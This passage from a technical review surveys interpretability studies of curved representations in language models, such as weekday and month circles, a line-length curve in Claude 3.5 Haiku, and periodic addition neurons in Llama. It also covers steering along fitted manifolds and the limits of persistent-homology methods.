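They then rebuilt the activations from one cluster's features and plotted them with PCA. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months each lay in order around a circle, as did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. The plots show the two components with the clearest circle, usually the second and third. The first component tracks how active the features are and sets the circle's radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone, as it was for head-direction cells in non-REM sleep.

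Engels and colleagues defined a representation as reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or are never active together. They used this definition to rule out two simpler features that only look like a circle together. One score measures how much knowing one coordinate helps predict the other, at the rotation where it helps least. A second score is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band across the plane. For the seven days of the week, evenly spaced around a circle, the band holds at most two. Combining the scores ranked the days 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th among 1,000 clusters in GPT-2. Combining them differently moved the months down to 105th.

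To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". At the day's token, they fitted a linear map from the top five principal components to a circle. They then moved the activation to another day's position on this circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation at that token.

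The circle therefore encodes the day of the week, but the experiment doesn't show that the model adds by rotating around it. GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the task. It answered 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly, when guessing would give about 7 and 12.

### A curve that tracks the length of a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to work out how long the current line is and whether the next word fits. In one prompt, the limit was 50 characters and the current line had 42. Adding "tin" would bring the line to 46, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model has to start a new line first.

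The researchers selected ten features from a dictionary of 10 million whose activity rose and fell smoothly with the number of characters in the line. They also averaged the residual stream after layer 2 for each character count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among these 150 averages, which lay along a twisting curve. Rebuilding the activations from only the ten features gave nearly the same curve.

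An ordinary linear probe would not have revealed the curvature, because a curve can advance steadily in one direction while it bends in others. A single straight direction predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985. Over this range of counts, this is an error of roughly 4 or 5 characters, similar to the error of 5 that Gurnee and colleagues report for a set of 150 classifiers.

The bends let the model fit many distinguishable counts into a few dimensions without making some vectors much longer than others. The curve also has ripples. The similarity between two counts falls as the gap between them grows, becomes negative and then rises again. Gurnee and colleagues found the same ripples in a toy model when they took 150 points around a circle, each similar only to its neighbours, and compressed them into five dimensions.

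They deleted the six-dimensional subspace from one early layer, which greatly increased the model's error only when the next token was a line break. Deleting a random subspace of the same size did not have this effect. They also replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts. Doing this within the six dimensions, at three early layers and the last two tokens, was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

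The model also computes with the curve. Some attention heads rotate it until each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, so they respond when the line is nearly full. Before the rotation, the vectors for a count and a width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, and afterwards it is close to 1. Here attention multiplies one position by another, as it does in the Clock account of modular addition.

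Betti numbers would be of little use for describing this representation. The counts run from 1 to 150 and don't wrap around, so the curve has two ends. Its Betti numbers are therefore (1, 0, 0), the same as a disc's.

### Addition in Llama

*The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) collects work on curved representations by researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Its post on a geometric calculator summarises *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which describes the closest counterpart in a large language model to neuron clusters.

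Feucht and colleagues examined how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which month is six months after August. They found that the model adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and then converts 14 to February, rather than rotating around a circle of twelve months.

The researchers first located the addition by training small subspaces at the last token, so that swapping a subspace's contents between two prompts would change the answer as if one quantity, such as the starting month, had changed. Just before the MLP of layer 18, swapping the subspace for the starting month gave the expected answer more than 95% of the time. Just after that MLP, the success rate fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the subspace for the result of the addition worked almost perfectly. The MLP therefore combines the inputs into the result.

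The researchers then selected the neurons in this layer that write to the result's subspace. For ordinary addition, they kept a neuron if the projection of its output vector onto the subspace was more than 0.4 times as long as the vector itself. For a random vector, this ratio would be about 0.06, because the subspace has 16 of the model's 4,096 dimensions. Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, passed. They form separate clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each cluster's activity repeats with the same period as the directions it writes to.

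Deleting the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Deleting all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. Most of that smaller drop came from errors on large numbers, so the threshold probably excludes some neurons with long periods.

Copying results between tasks gives clear evidence against a twelve-month circle. In a month question such as "twenty months after October", the sum is 30 (20 + 10). Sums of 9 and 21 both mean September, so they would occupy the same point on the circle. But when Feucht and colleagues copied the result from month questions into ordinary addition prompts, the model distinguished the two sums. It gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct. Even when the model had answered the month question wrongly, 63% of the copied results produced the correct sum.

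The month circle exists at the month's own token, but at the last token, probes found no reliable circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition. This suggests a narrower reading of Engels and colleagues' intervention, in which the circle represents the month the question starts from and a different mechanism does the addition. This remains an inference because the two papers used different versions of Llama.

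Llama's neurons also differ from ReLU neurons in that each takes two weighted sums of its input, passes one through a smooth function and multiplies the result by the other sum. At least in the calendar and clock tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one sum that follows the starting point and another that follows the number to add. Such a neuron can multiply a wave in a by a wave in b without relying on a ReLU to create the product. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* had already concluded that three mid-sized models represent numbers on helices and add them with the Clock algorithm.

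Feucht and colleagues also steered the model by using probes trained only on ordinary addition to move its activation to another position on the circles for several periods. The model's answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours changed as predicted, but the researchers had to enlarge the circles tenfold. They acknowledge that these features alone may not fully override the rest of the computation.

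### Steering along a curve

Steering a model means changing its activations while it runs, usually by adding a fixed vector. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* whether it is better to follow the curve on which the activations lie. They mainly used layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B and simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages.

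They averaged the activations for each possible answer in 64 principal components, then drew a smooth curve (a cubic spline) through the averages in the answers' natural order. They drew a second curve through the model's average output probabilities. The curves were closed for weekdays and months and open for letters and ages.

Moving along the activation curve from Monday to Thursday shifted probability through Tuesday and Wednesday, while moving in a straight line made probability jump between days that are not neighbours. Each path's score measured how far its outputs strayed from the output curve, so lower scores meant more natural outputs.

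They also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, without requiring these to follow the activation curve. The last two columns give the R² of that path and of a straight line against the activation curve:

| Task | Straying, along the curve | Straying, straight line | R², path found from outputs | R², straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
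| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The reverse test is more informative than the forward test because it could have revealed a quite different route. The forward test's result follows partly from how the researchers drew the curve, since a path through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday will produce those answers on the way to Thursday.

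Wurgaft and colleagues also gave the model random walks on a grid or cylinder whose positions were labeled with arbitrary words. In the 5 × 5 grid, steering along one coordinate of the fitted surface changed the position along one axis and barely changed it along the other. In a small network trained to predict video of a car in a valley, steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering in a straight line produced blurred or ambiguous images.

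The benefit of steering along a curved path instead of a straight line seems to depend on the curvature of the representation. *Curveball Steering* (2026) tested steering on artificial activations that lay on curved surfaces in 512 dimensions, and found that the advantage over straight-line steering grew with the curvature. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steered a language model's estimate of the mean of a set of numbers. A straight path moved the outputs far from distributions with the intended spread, while a path that followed the activations kept them much closer.

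### Seven days or a continuous ring

A curve drawn through the average activations for the seven days of the week includes points between the days, but the model may never use those points. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that Mistral 7B does use them. "Very early on Monday" shifted the activation towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" shifted it towards Tuesday.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. They used the same kind of spline as Wurgaft and colleagues, but steered at layer 2 as well as layer 28. In Llama, steering at layer 28 changed the output smoothly, while steering at layer 2 changed it in steps, with little effect near each day and rapid change between days. Layer 28 is so close to the output that a gradual change there reaches the logits almost directly, whereas later layers can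 amplify or suppress a change made at layer 2.

Next, Gupta and colleagues measured how strongly small changes at layer 2 affected layer 28. Sensitivity was lowest at the seven days, and these low-sensitivity regions extended inwards and outwards like spokes. Part of the pattern came from the logits of the weekday names, but a weaker version remained without them. They caution that low sensitivity may not reliably identify the states a model uses.

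Their test of time is more direct. If the ring represented time continuously, the midnights at either end of a day would lie about 26° from the day's centre. No clock time caused a shift of more than 6.3°, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similar shifts. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Steering equally far along the difference between late and early, a direction outside the ring's plane, moved the prediction 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier.

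When prompts gave two days equal weight, the activation moved 21% to 27% closer to the centre but stayed near one day's spoke, so uncertainty between days did not fill the gaps between spokes either. As on the Pizza disc, the angle encodes the value and the radius encodes how strongly the network represents it.

Gupta and colleagues also examined 32,799 excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday. At first the days were scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius. For each excerpt, they replaced the weekday with each of the other six, then subtracted the average of the seven versions. This reduced the scatter to 0.23, compared with a distance of 0.90 between neighbouring days. The earlier words had mostly shifted the whole ring rather than rotating days into the gaps. Any topological measurement would need the same correction, because pooling shifted copies of a ring can fill its hole.

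Persistent homology could not determine whether the gaps between points on the circle are meaningful. Seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 produce a loop that lasts from a distance of 0.87 to 1.95, regardless of what the model does between them. This question did not arise for modular addition, because its inputs are whole numbers and a perfect Clock consists of 59 separate points.

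Weekdays are an unfavourable case for finding continuous representations, because writers almost always name exactly one of the seven days. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work.

### Can the selection create the shape?

Several of these studies found a circle only after fitting their data to one, and such a fit can succeed even when the activations have no circular order. If the activations for the seven days were all equally far apart, they would have no order, but they would span six dimensions, and a linear map could place them on a circle in calendar order, alphabetical order or any other. A linear map from five of those dimensions, chosen at random, would still capture on average five sixths of the variation in the days' positions on the circle.

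PCA gives some protection because it ignores the labels. On the months and weekdays questions, Engels and colleagues found circles in the two leading components at many layers. The order of the points is also evidence. Ignoring rotation and reflection, seven days can lie around a circle in 360 different orders, and twelve months in about 20 million. Months are therefore very unlikely to fall in calendar order by chance, but calendar order is weaker evidence for days if someone has looked at many planes. Gupta and colleagues avoided choosing a plane by checking, in the full residual stream, that the shortest closed route through the averages for the seven days followed the calendar.

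Engels and colleagues also intervened with the plane from the autoencoder, which they had found without training on the weekday questions. They measured the original answer's logit minus the target's, so a negative value means the intervention worked. The fitted circle worked better than the autoencoder's plane at layer 8 of Mistral 7B, where they had trained the circle (−2.58 against −2.01). When they applied the same two layer-8 probes at layer 6, the plane still worked (−2.32) but the circle did not (0.03).

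Feucht and colleagues trained probes for every period from 1 to 150, and only those for 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 gave reliable results. The lack of reliable results for other periods, such as 7 and 12, is evidence that the waves are not an artifact of the method. The probes also had an effect on calendar questions, which were not used to train them. This is further evidence that the selected directions matter.

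Wurgaft and colleagues report that distances along the activation curve match distances along the output curve, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.999, but this result needs a stronger control. If the points for the seven days of the week were all equally far from one another, a closed spline through them in calendar order would still have seven equal arcs, so two such sets of points would match perfectly even though neither had any order. Fitting the curves through the points in a shuffled order would show how much of the correlation comes from the method.

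Straight-line distances between the averages are better evidence, because the fit does not force neighbouring days to be close. For weekdays, these distances correlated at 0.89 with distances along the output curve. A perfect circle would give 0.99 and unordered points would give no correlation, so the order of the weekdays appears to be real.

Other researchers are trying to do without the labels. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns the surface from the activations instead of drawing a curve through labelled averages, but still uses Wurgaft and colleagues' output curve to score the results. The Goodfire series also includes a method that searches for curved representations among the features of a sparse autoencoder.

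Interventions address a different part of the objection by showing that a subspace can affect the model's answer. But any subspace that contains the relevant information may do so, whatever the shape of the representation inside it. Gurnee and colleagues' random subspaces and Gupta and colleagues' random directions therefore control only for relevance. Testing the shape requires moving the representation to positions where a rival shape would predict a different result, as with the sums 9 and 21.

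### Persistent homology on whole layers

Athreya and Rosen's method, HOLE, applies persistent homology to a whole layer, which avoids selecting neurons or features. They used it on two image classifiers and on the language model BERT, which they had label names in news text. Their clusters are sets of inputs, not sets of neurons.

HOLE counts only connected pieces, and the researcher checks whether inputs of the same class join first. This helps researchers find the layer at which a network separates its classes. In a vision transformer, the classes merged quickly at layer 9 but stayed apart over a wider range of scales at layer 11. Athreya and Rosen note that when persistent homology counts only connected pieces, it gives essentially the same information as a standard clustering method that always merges the two closest pieces.

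HOLE can't identify the shape of a neuron cluster. A disc, a circle, an annulus and a torus are each a single connected piece, so HOLE would not distinguish them even if it were applied to the right neurons. Its default distance also compares only the directions of vectors, so it would merge all points on a Pizza disc that lie in the same direction from the centre, making the disc indistinguishable from a circle.

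Classes themselves can form a loop, as the 59 answers do in modular addition and the seven days of the week do in a language model. Athreya and Rosen leave out loops because they argue that a loop describes the shape of one class and not how classes separate, but that isn't true in these cases.

HOLE also uses the class labels to choose the scale it displays. Its score for each scale gives 70% of the weight to purity, the share of inputs that belong to their piece's most common class, and 30% to keeping each class in one piece. A score near 0.7 is not evidence of structure. With 200 images in ten equal classes, a perfect match between pieces and classes scores 1, but making each image its own piece still scores 0.715, because a piece with one image is always pure.

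### The comparison with modular addition

The studies differ in how they establish a shape and in how many models they examine:

| Study | Models | Main evidence for the shape |
|---|---|---|
| Engels and colleagues | GPT-2, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | PCA plots and scores for reducibility |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | PCA plots, variance and similarities between counts |
| Feucht and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Projections onto planes from trained probes |
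| Wurgaft and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and a small video model | Distances along fitted curves and surfaces |
| Gupta and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, GPT-2 XL | Positions and sensitivity around a fitted ring |
| Athreya and Rosen | Two image classifiers and BERT | Connected pieces only |

None of these studies counts loops to establish that a representation is a circle or a torus. Those that cover several language models compare a few finished models that differ in size, architecture and training data, not hundreds of networks that differ only in their random seed. They can show that a circle recurs, but not how often training produces it or which design choices change it.

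Llama's 28 addition neurons would allow a closer comparison. Adding numbers from 1 to 100 involves only 10,000 input pairs, so a researcher could record the neurons' responses to all of them. The two weighted sums of each neuron in the period-10 cluster would give a point cloud, and its Betti numbers and principal components could show whether it forms a torus, a disc or a circle. But the clusters are small, averaging about five neurons per period, with only two for period 2.

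Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues don't extend their claim of universality from modular addition to language models.
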